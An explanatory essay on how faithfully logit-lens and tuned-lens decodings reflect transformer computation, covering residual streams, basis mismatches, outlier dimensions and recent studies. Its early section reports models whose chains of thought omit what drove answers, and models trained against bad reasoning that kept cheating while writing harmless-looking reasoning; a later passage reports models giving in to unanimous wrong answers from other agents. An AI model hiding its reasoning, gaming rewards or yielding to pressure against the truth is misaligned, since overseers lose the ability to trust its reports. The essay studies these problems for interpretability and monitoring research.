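# How faithful are intermediate-layer decodings of transformer computation?

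## How a transformer forms an answer, and what "faithful" could mean

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Nobody can read these numbers directly, so since 2020 researchers have built lenses, which are fixed procedures that turn such a list into ranked words. Many treat those words as evidence of how a model reached its answer. How strong that evidence is depends on how a transformer computes and on which conclusion a reader wants to draw.

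### From text to probabilities

A transformer works on tokens: words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It begins by replacing each token of the prompt with a vector, an ordered list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries. From then on it keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the rule as

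h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and F(h(l)) is what that layer adds. Each layer has its own F, which consists of two parts. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that handles one position at a time, transforms what has arrived there.

In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the vector at the last position starts out as little more than a code for the word "is". Attention has to bring in "legs", "spins" and "webs" from earlier positions before the vector can point to a number. Each step adds to the vector, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers thought to read a middle layer with the tools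 meant for the last one because both vectors have the same length and the later layers add to the earlier vector without replacing it.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector by scaling its numbers to a standard overall size and multiplying each by a learned weight. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row of weights per token in the vocabulary. This table has about 50,000 rows in OpenAI's early GPT-2 and more than 250,000 in BLOOM, an openly available model. The multiplication gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

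Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the last vector, after normalization, is (2, 1).

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| "6" | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| "web" | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The model would most likely answer "8". It would then append that token to the text and run again to get the next one.

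A lens produces the same kind of table from a middle layer, and researchers compare the two tables using standard measures. KL divergence is the average gap, usually in bits, between the log-probabilities that two distributions give to the same tokens, weighted by the first distribution. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. If a lens gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the divergence of the final distribution from that readout would be about 0.61 bits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the text that actually follows. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A token's rank is its place in the list sorted by probability, so "8" has rank 1 in the final layer here and rank 2 in the lens readout.

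### Why anyone decodes a middle layer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this chain of thought would be the easiest way to learn where an answer came from, but it may leave out what drove the answer. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a test of this. The researchers put hints into test questions, picked out the cases where the hint had affected the answer, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Their summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, reports that it did so 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

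Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The rates also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. Anthropic's researchers pointed out that their questions could be answered without it, and a model has less room to leave things out when it has to write to solve the task. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites an evaluation by Guan and colleagues that found most current frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable through their chains of thought. The same paper lists practices that can make models less monitorable, such as penalizing bad reasoning during training. In work by Baker and colleagues, models trained this way kept cheating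 but wrote reasoning that looked harmless.

Some answers come with no written reasoning. Subramani told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to give its final answer as its first token. One question was to name a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain that brewers use for sake. The model has to find the grain and then the name without writing down either. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Subramani acknowledges that the model may reach some of these answers without taking every step internally, though this seemed unlikely for most of the questions.

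Measurements over whole sets of tasks show the same jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5, with no chain of thought, had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and that this time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but warns that the model nearly saturates the test set. Any intermediate steps behind these answers exist only in the residual stream.

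GPT-6 Astra may also be a looped transformer, according to unconfirmed reports that Raschka discusses. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once, so "the state at layer 20" is ambiguous unless one also specifies the pass.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An interpretation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users of the tool would get better at telling good answers from bad ones, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decides. They conclude from this that human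 judgment should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could recognize a faithful interpretation by looking at it would already understand the model.

This mistake is easy to make with lens readouts. Any English speaker would expect "spider" as the step between "spins webs" and "8", so seeing it in a readout is convincing whether or not it contributed to the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines the idea more precisely for chains of thought. The prompt must influence the answer through the written reasoning and by no other route. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer.

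These definitions do not apply directly to lenses, because the model never takes a lens's readout as input. It does take in its own written reasoning, so that text can be part of what causes the answer. At best, a readout identifies something on the path from prompt to answer, and an experimenter has to change the decoded vector itself to show this.

### Four claims a readout might support

Suppose that a lens applied to a middle layer at the end of the spider prompt ranks "spider" and "8" near the top. "Spider" is an unspoken intermediate, a concept that the model has to work out to reach its answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. A reader could draw four different conclusions from this result, and each needs its own evidence.

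A presence claim is that the layer contains the information, meaning that one can recover from this vector that the animal is a spider. Supporting it takes many prompts, some that imply a spider in different words (such as the creature that Athena made of Arachne) and others that imply other animals, because with a single wording the lens might be reacting to "webs". A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize a concept from the vectors. A powerful enough probe can find patterns in noise, so careful studies also train one on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the real one does. If a probe or lens fails to find the information, that proves little, since the information may be there in a form it cannot pick up. Barez and colleagues say that probing can properly establish presence. Their list of improper uses includes inferring that the model uses the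 information and evaluating a model's safety from probing results.

A prediction claim, which concerns "8" instead of "spider", is that the readout at this layer matches the model's eventual output. The evidence for it is agreement between the readout and the final distribution over many prompts, measured by KL divergence or rank. Testing this requires only running the model and comparing the two, without intervening on the computation.

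For the same reason, such agreement, however close, cannot establish a use claim, which holds that the model computes with the content the lens reads. For example, a layer's vector might have just two numbers, a and b. Earlier layers set both to 1 when the prompt is about a spider and both to 0 when it is about an ant. Later layers use only b, and answer "8" if it is 1 and "6" if it is 0. A lens that reads only a will match the output on every such prompt. But if we set a to 0 by hand on a spider prompt, the readout changes to "6" while the model still answers "8". Testing on ordinary text could not reveal this, because a and b always change together there. The readout and the answer agree because both depend on the prompt, but the answer does not depend on what the lens reads.

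Something close to this happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave the model short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. When the passage was in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the task was. They then swapped the "Spanish" and "French" content that their lens reads. The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Continuing in Spanish evidently required information about the language, but the model got it from something other than what the lens was reading. A use claim therefore has to be about a specific task.

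The evidence that a model uses a piece of information comes from interventions. Belrose and colleagues say an interpretation should predict what will happen when someone alters the model's weights or internal states. In practice, researchers treat a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across the numbers of the vector, and change how much of that pattern the vector contains. This approximation works for many concepts but fails for some.

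Ablation removes the direction. If the model relies on "spider", this should lower the probability of "8" more than removing a random direction does. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If a model answers 90 of 100 such prompts correctly before ablation and 18 after, the score is 0.8. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the information or compute the answer another way.

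A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions in the vector, such as those for "spider" and "ant", and then lets the computation continue. It tests a riskier prediction than ablation does, because the output should change to one particular wrong answer, "6", which merely damaging the vector would seldom produce. Gurnee and colleagues did get "6" from this prompt.

A coverage claim, the most demanding of the four, is that the readout leaves out nothing important to the answer. "Spider" and "8" alone can hardly meet this standard for the spider prompt, because the later layers also need the information that the question is about legs and that a number should come next. To test coverage, one would keep only the content identified in the readout, replace the rest of the vector with neutral values, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no interpretation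 passes this kind of test perfectly, because an interpretation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

Coverage matters most when a readout shows nothing alarming. If "deceive" never appears in a model's lists, its absence is informative only to the extent that the lens would have shown the word if the model had been using the concept.

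## The logit lens and the mismatch between layers

The simplest lens, the logit lens, decodes a middle layer's vector as though it came from the last layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), working mainly with the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

GPT-2 uses the same table to turn each input token into a vector and to turn the final vector into a score for every token. The first vector represents the input token and the last represents the prediction, so both can be read as words. It was therefore natural to try decoding the vectors in between with the same table.

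### What GPT-2's middle layers showed

The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. For each position and every other layer, nostalgebraist printed the token with the highest score. Many of the wrong tokens were sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the top token in earlier layers was "enormous" or "massive". After "aut", it was first "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive". After "175", it was "million" in some layers and a comma in the final output, although the real text continues with "billion". From earlier to later layers, the top tokens tended to change from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind, and then to better guesses, though some phases were sometimes missing.

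Listing only the top token at each layer doesn't show how close the other tokens came, so the post also tracks how the model's final prediction ranked in each earlier layer. In most cases, that prediction was already near the top by the middle of the network. The KL divergence between the readout and the final distribution also fell fairly smoothly after the first layer.

The input tokens almost never showed up in the decodings. After a single layer, the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual handover in the middle of the network, and speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space". Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring from the input as well, and nostalgebraist added the results to the post. KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped, so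 a large value need not mean a large jump. The jump was far smaller when measured from the input, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands. Rank 1,000 is in the top 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary.

Another example in the post shows how much the lens can miss. The prompt repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" and stops just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the word, but the word ranks low in the readouts until the last few layers. The model must have kept "plasma" somewhere to copy it. Attention may have moved it from the earlier position only at the end, or it may have arrived sooner in a form that the lens does not decode. The readouts at the last position fit both explanations.

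The post supports the prediction claim that GPT-2's middle-layer readouts are often close to its output on these passages. It does not support a use claim, because nostalgebraist did not intervene on the vectors. It does not support a coverage claim either, and nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

It also explains why the trick might have failed. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the incoming vector in some arbitrary way. The rotations would lose no information and the model's outputs would stay the same, but multiplying one of its middle vectors by the output table would produce garbage. So two models with identical outputs can give different results under the logit lens.

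nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 would avoid such rotations. Each layer adds to the vector, so leaving most of it alone is the easy option. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favors many small changes over one large change. As a rough illustration, one change of size 1 costs 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 cost 0.1 in total. These are good reasons to expect directions to stay roughly the same from layer to layer, but nothing forces them to.

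### Setting the later layers to zero

The formula for the lens follows from the rule that layers only add. The final vector equals the vector at layer l plus everything that layer l and the later layers add to it:

h(final) = h(l) + [F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L))]

where L is the last layer. The model normalizes this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W to get its logits. The logit lens does the same after setting the whole bracket to zero:

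logits of the model = norm(h(final)) × W

logit lens at layer l = norm(h(l)) × W

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) states that applying the lens amounts to assuming that the remaining contributions add up to zero. They don't, since the later layers would then have no effect on the output. The lens can still give nearly the right ranking if their sum is small or if it raises the logits of all the leading tokens by similar amounts. Later layers that only make the vector longer also do no harm, because normalization cancels changes in length, but layers that change its direction can make the decoding inaccurate.

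This derivation applies to the common design in which each layer normalizes its own input but not the running sum itself. For these models, researchers have tried several decodings that keep slightly more of the model than the logit lens does.

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the basic lens failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. The alternative was to run the intermediate vector h(l) through the last layer before decoding it, which gives norm(h(l) + F_L(h(l))) × W, where F_L is what the last layer adds. This keeps the last layer's usual final adjustments, but applies them to a vector from much earlier in the network, which the layer was not trained on. Belrose and colleagues found the variant only partly successful. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

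One can also decode only what a single layer adds, F(h(l)), which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls direct logit attribution. Apart from normalization, the final logits are a sum of such contributions, so each layer's share is well defined. But this share includes only the layer's direct effect on the output. A layer that writes "spider" into the residual stream might add almost nothing to the logit for "8" and still be essential, because later layers use "spider" to produce "8".

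Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, place the logit lens within a more general method. They start from the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there, plus a term for its slope, plus terms for its curvature and so on. A jet of order k is such a series cut off after the k-th derivative. Write dec(x) for the model's decoding step, norm(x) × W. Its first-order expansion around the middle vector is

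dec(h(final)) ≈ dec(h(l)) + D(h(l)) × (h(final) − h(l))

where D(h(l)) is the derivative of the decoding step at h(l). Order zero keeps only dec(h(l)), which is the logit lens. The logit lens is thus the crudest member of a family, and one can ask what the next members would add.

Chen and colleagues tried higher orders on GPT-Neo-2.7B and found the readouts more meaningful than those of the logit lens. Over 100 example sentences, the first-order versions also correlated better with the models' outputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the higher orders may give more faithful interpretations.

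I would discount some of that agreement, however — it comes partly from the formula.

The extra term contains h(final) − h(l), which is everything the later layers added. Without normalization, decoding is multiplication by W, and the right-hand side becomes h(l)W + (h(final) − h(l))W. This simplifies to h(final)W, the model's own output, for every layer l. With normalization, the h(l) terms no longer cancel exactly, but the first-order readout still depends on the later layers, so it doesn't describe layer l alone.

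Chen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The remainder of an expansion does not generally vanish at higher orders, and a model has many possible expansions. They present the method as a way to rewrite a computation so that people can inspect its parts.

### Constant additions and outsized numbers

The logit lens is especially misleading when the sum of the later layers' updates has an average far from zero. Suppose a model with no normalization has a vocabulary of two tokens, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "the". The later layers add (0, 2) on every prompt, perhaps because "the" is a common word. If the vector at the middle layer is (1, 0), the lens gives "Paris" 73%, but the model ends at (1, 2) and gives "the" 73%. The middle layer can leave out the boost for "the" because the later layers always add it, but the lens decodes the vector without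 that boost.

For this reason, Belrose and colleagues call the choice of zero somewhat arbitrary. Replacing the bracket with a learned constant for each layer would completely fix the toy model.

GPT-Neo's input token vectors also share a large constant component. A commenter on the post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reported that the vectors have an average length of 11.4, while their mean has a length of 11, so nearly all of each vector is the same for every token. The average cosine similarity between two token vectors was 0.93 before the mean was subtracted and 0.0024 afterwards, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. Arora remarked in the same thread that GPT-Neo's later layers have to account for this offset. This may be part of why decoding works better with the last layer left in, although nobody in the thread tested it.

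A few very large numbers can also distort a readout. Belrose and colleagues note that transformer vectors often contain a handful of "rogue dimensions", entries that vary far more than the rest, and that these are unevenly spread across the layers. Normalization divides the whole vector by a measure of its size, so one very large entry shrinks all the others. Take the vector (2, 1, 0), where the first two entries are the scores for two tokens. Dividing by the root mean square and applying the softmax to the two scores gives probabilities of 68% and 32%. Changing the third entry to 100 makes the divisor about 45 times larger, and the probabilities become 50.4% and 49.6%, even if that entry has no direct effect on either token. If the unembedding matrix does give the third entry some weight, the tokens whose scores it raises can fill the whole list of top predictions.

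Newer models differ widely in how large these entries get. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found entries of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, reached in their final layers. In models with very large middle-layer entries, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variation at those depths, while the other models needed hundreds. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the large entries in Llama-3.2-1B to a single jump at the second layer, after which the residual stream carries them until the late layers.

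Training these entries away looks difficult. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters that decode the answer only from a separate, protected channel. The large entries reappeared inside that channel, in a fixed dimension at the first token, and pressure to keep the channel sparse only made them larger. Removing an outlier direction after training can badly damage a model's performance. But where the outlier occurs mainly at the first token, a researcher can avoid much of the problem by reading other positions.

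### The same word along a different axis

A lens can fail even when no entry is unusually large and the later layers add nothing on average. Keep the rows Paris = (1, 0) and the = (0, 1), and suppose that a middle layer has settled on Paris but stores it as (0, 2). The lens computes

score of "Paris" = 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0

score of "the" = 0 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

Since e² is about 7.39, "the" gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%, and "Paris" gets 12%. Swapping the two axes before decoding turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), which gives "Paris" the 88%. This is a basis mismatch, in which the middle layer has the right content but represents it in different coordinates from those the unembedding matrix uses.

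To answer "Paris", the model has to make the same correction. It can erase the old entry and write a new one by adding (2, −2), a step the lens leaves out.

Someone who saw "the" at 88% might not suspect a problem, because "the" is a reasonable continuation of "The capital of France is" and GPT-2's early readouts were full of such shallow guesses. They could wrongly conclude that the model starts with a common word here and works out the capital later. The opposite error is also possible. If this layer stores "the" as (2, 0), the lens will return "Paris" at 88% even though the layer doesn't encode "Paris", and on a prompt about France that would look like an excellent readout. A plausible token therefore cannot show that the bases match. A better check would use many prompts with different known contents and see whether the readouts change with them.

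Real networks are unlikely to swap axes so neatly. Some directions may stay the same across layers while others change, so the same layer could give good readouts for some concepts and bad ones for others.

Belrose and colleagues looked for signs of such changes in the open model Pythia 12B. For each layer they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the vector varies and which entries vary together. They compared these matrices across layers using cosine similarity, which ignores overall size. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison at first. After these were removed, the matrices gradually became less similar as the distance between layers grew. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply even from those just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it decodes every layer as though it were the last.

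Covariance alone cannot prove that the same content has moved to new directions. Layers also compute new content, and that would change the matrix too. Better evidence comes from changing the coordinates and seeing whether readable content appears. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) does this for a model that completes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, in which "worst" answers "best". With the logit lens, the step from "best" to "worst" was visible only in layers 9 to 11, and everything before that looked like noise. A tuned lens, which learns a change of coordinates for each layer, made it visible six layers earlier. (A learned map brings risks of its own, because it may supply part of the answer.)

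If a change of coordinates can make an unreadable token list readable, an unreadable list is poor evidence that a layer lacks some information. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found an extreme case by asking Qwen3-8B how many times an animal appears in a passage. Linear probes recovered the count from the model's vectors almost perfectly, explaining up to 99.7% of its variation (R² = 0.997). But at the last layer, the correct digit had a median rank of around 55,000 in a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The directions that encode the count were almost at right angles to the digits' rows in the unembedding matrix, so moving along them barely changes any digit's score. The cosine similarity was at most 0.032, about what one would expect from random directions.

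The lens was right about the output in this case, since at the last layer it is identical to the model's own decoding step. The model does count badly, and it picked the right digit 13.7% of the time even when Garcia allowed only digits. Retraining just the nine digit rows raised this to 60.7%, so a good deal of information about the count had reached the last position without affecting the answer. The retrained model still scored 0% when it could write freely. The probe's R² was already 0.977 at the first layer, where the model has had little chance to count, so the probe may have picked up something that is merely correlated with the count.

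The rank cutoff used to count a token as present can matter as much as the mismatch in coordinates between layers. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After a model had answered correctly, scripted agents unanimously insisted on a wrong answer, and the model had to answer again. Ni and Zou measured how often the unstated intermediate ("Spain" in this example) appeared in the top 100 tokens just before the second answer, then subtracted the same rate for an unrelated control. In the cases where Gemma-4-E4B gave in, the difference was only 0.05 with the logit lens.

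Without the cutoff, the logit lens still ranked the original country, city or other intermediate above the control, although this score might suggest that "Spain" had disappeared. Someone who reads only the top of the list will miss even a large rise, such as from rank 40,000 to rank 2,000.

Gemma's readouts were much better when it kept its answer. The logit lens scored 0.54 in those cases, compared with 0.78 before the other agents spoke. A model may have been less confident from the start on the questions where it gives in, so the groups are not strictly comparable. Still, the same lens, applied to the same layers of the same model, can be useful or nearly uninformative depending on the answer the model is about to give.

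### Repeated inputs and favored words

Some readouts are legible but uninformative. Belrose and colleagues found that in the open models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. At the end of the spider prompt, such a readout would be "is". In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist saw that input tokens almost never appeared, so the same lens can extract different kinds of information from different models.

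Models that use the same table for input and output are prone to this echo. Arora notes that decoding GPT-2's starting vectors directly returns nearly every token as itself. Any part of the starting vector that survives in a middle layer will therefore raise the input token's rank. McCormick (2025) points out that many newer models, including Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3, have separate input and output tables, and doubts whether decoding works for them. Researchers can still apply the lens to these models because its formula needs only the output table. But leftover input may decode as an unrelated word, which is harder to recognize than a repetition of the input token.

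The logit lens is also biased toward some tokens regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large body of text and computed the KL divergence between these averages and those of the model's final probabilities. The divergence would be zero for an unbiased lens, even one that was often wrong about particular prompts. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits, which means that the lens's average probability for a typical token, weighted by how often the model predicts it, is too low by a factor of 16 to 32. Between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, the divergence is only 0.0068 bits, a typical difference in probability of about half a percent, although the larger model is about 75 times the size of the smaller.

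This creates a problem for a popular description of the lens. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents the sequence of readouts as an "evolution of belief". Belrose and colleagues object that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. Someone who knew which tokens the lens assigns too little probability could bet on them at every middle layer and make money on average. At least part of the change from layer to layer therefore comes from the lens's bias shrinking, even if the model has extracted no new information from the prompt.

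Different lenses can give opposite results for the same layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominated the logit lens's early readouts, while the tuned lens mostly returned very common ones. The paper attributes the logit lens's result to its inability to decode early layers. This could happen as it does in the toy model where later layers always add a boost for "the", because a lens that leaves out the boost will overrate rare words.

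A control can keep such preferences from being mistaken for findings. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested lenses on a language model that receives images through an adapter, a component that turns patches of an image into vectors. The researchers counted how often "dog" outranked "cat" on patches showing dogs, then subtracted how often it did so on patches showing cats. A lens that always prefers "dog" would be right on every dog patch but score zero after the subtraction. The logit lens came close to this, wrongly ranking "dog" above "cat" on patches showing cats until about layer 45. Its score was unstable before about layer 50 and dropped to zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43.

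### How the lens behaves on recent models

BLOOM, OPT and GPT-Neo are old models, and newer ones may not share their particular failures. The general pattern of unreadable early layers and clear late ones has persisted, but the depth at which readouts become useful varies by model and task.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering the model's layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of depth. On a prompt with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Across their tests, useful intermediates began to appear at around layer 62. On two other prompts, one containing a fluorescent protein's sequence and the other a face drawn in text characters, the output was mostly noise throughout. The logit lens showed only the next token in the last few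 layers, which leaves roughly layers 62 to 92 for reading intermediate steps.

Even so, Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens "a very useful tool" in practice. An outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), reports a replication of the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the four main claims it identifies in the paper is that both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can find intermediate variables, but that the Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes between layers, works better.

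The change can be abrupt in models that take speech as input. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the model's eventual top token was among the lens's top three at each layer. For Kimi-Audio, the rate was zero before layer 19, rose sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed steadily from layer 21 onward. These rates measure only whether the lens recovers the coming output, so they don't establish whether Kimi-Audio's early layers lacked the answer or held it in other coordinates.

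Some researchers now account for these limits in their methods. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used only the last ten layers, where pieces of romanized words were visible. It treats the readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of what causes the output. Restricting the range this way avoids much of the noise, but choosing layers because their readouts look right makes those readouts weaker evidence that the lens is working. Ni and Zou guarded against a similar problem by choosing their layers on one set of questions and testing on another. Even then, their rule for Qwen3.6-27B selected layers where the Jacobian lens had already beaten the logit lens, so the logit lens's score of 0.00 on that model is less informative than its 0.05 on Gemma, where they chose the layers without using its results.

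One advantage of the logit lens over its successors is that it requires no fitting. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that two lenses that differ only in the text used to fit them can return different tokens for the same vectors.

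## The tuned lens, a trained correction for each layer

The logit lens decodes every layer with settings that fit only the last one. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues added a trained correction for each layer and called the result the tuned lens. It predicts a model's output from the middle layers much better than the logit lens does. But this training can also hide the intermediate steps that many people use a lens to find.

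### From a constant to a matrix

The logit lens replaces everything the later layers add with zero. Belrose and colleagues start by replacing it with a constant vector b instead, trained separately for each layer. For the toy model whose later layers always boost "the", training would find b = (0, 2), exactly what those layers add.

A constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't repair a basis mismatch, where the correction has to depend on the vector. Belrose and colleagues therefore also multiplied the vector by a trained matrix A:

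TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b) = norm(A h + b) × W

Multiplying by a matrix can rotate a vector, stretch it and mix its entries. For instance, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the two axes, which is how the earlier example recovered "Paris". The matrix and the constant are together called the layer's translator.

For the largest GPT-2, whose vectors have 1,600 numbers, a translator has about 2.6 million adjustable numbers. An alternative is to train a new unembedding matrix for each layer, each with about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that these matrices needed considerably more training than translators and often ended up with worse perplexity.

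### Training on the model's own output

Training a tuned lens leaves the model unchanged. Belrose and colleagues ran each model on ordinary text, decoded its layers with the lens, and adjusted A and b to reduce the average KL divergence of the model's final distribution from the readout over that text. Each translator started as the identity map, so the tuned lens initially matched the logit lens exactly.

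Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Where possible, Belrose and colleagues used text that the model's developers had held back from its training, and they set some of this text aside for testing. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. The team released trained lenses for widely used models.

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's own output instead of the token that actually comes next in the text. They chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned, a known problem with probes trained on correct answers. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", while one of its middle layers contains enough information to work out "Canberra". Training on the correct token would favor a lens that returns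 "Canberra", even though the model never uses that information, whereas training on the model's output favors "Sydney".

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trains lenses on both targets. It gives the same reason for preferring the model's output, which is that the lens then cannot learn information beyond what the model has already computed. That is true of the model as a whole, but not of the layer the lens reads, because the output also includes what the model computes in later layers. Training on the output prevents the lens from learning facts that never affect the output, but still allows it to learn facts that the model has not yet computed at that layer.

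### What improved

The tuned lens gave plausible predictions in models where the logit lens had failed. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, sensible words appeared many layers earlier than with the logit lens, and the bias toward particular tokens fell sharply. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens on all the model families that Belrose and colleagues tested, which included models as large as GPT-NeoX-20B. On BLOOM 560M, its perplexity was lower whether or not they kept the model's last layer as part of the lens.

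Much of this is expected, because training directly reduces the gap between the lens's readout and the model's output. The results still show that a fixed affine map is enough to close much of that gap, and that it works on text the lens was not trained on. They are good evidence for prediction claims about these models.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found a similar improvement. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned map. The map helped only in these layers, because the logit lens could already decode the deep ones.

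Belrose and colleagues also tested whether a translator trained for one layer works on another. They measured how much cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) rose compared with using the translator on its own layer. In Pythia 12B, this penalty was small for nearby layers. It was also smaller for pairs of layers whose vectors had similar covariance matrices. The Spearman rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. We would expect this if translators mainly correct for gradual changes in coordinates. However, nearby layers are similar in many ways, and the correlation does not distinguish a change of coordinates from a change in content.

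The transfer penalty was also higher for a translator trained on a layer with unusually large entries and tested on a layer without them than for the reverse.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether a lens trained on one model works on another. They combined LLaMA 13B's translators with the unembedding matrix of Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on conversations, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the lens trained on Vicuna. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference.

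They concluded that fine-tuning barely changes the representations the tuned lens uses. This saves the work of training a new lens for every variant of a model. It also suggests a way to monitor fine-tuning, since a sudden drop in a transferred lens's accuracy would mean that something had changed. Steady accuracy would not show that nothing had changed, because fine-tuning could change directions that contribute little to next-token predictions on the test text.

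### Prediction depth

Perplexity and KL divergence are close to what the lens was trained on, so a more independent test compares its readouts with the model's training history. The prediction depth of an example is the number of layers after which the top token in the readout stops changing. If the top token becomes "8" at layer 20 of 36 and stays there, the prediction depth is 20. Examples with a greater prediction depth should be harder, and so should take the model longer to learn.

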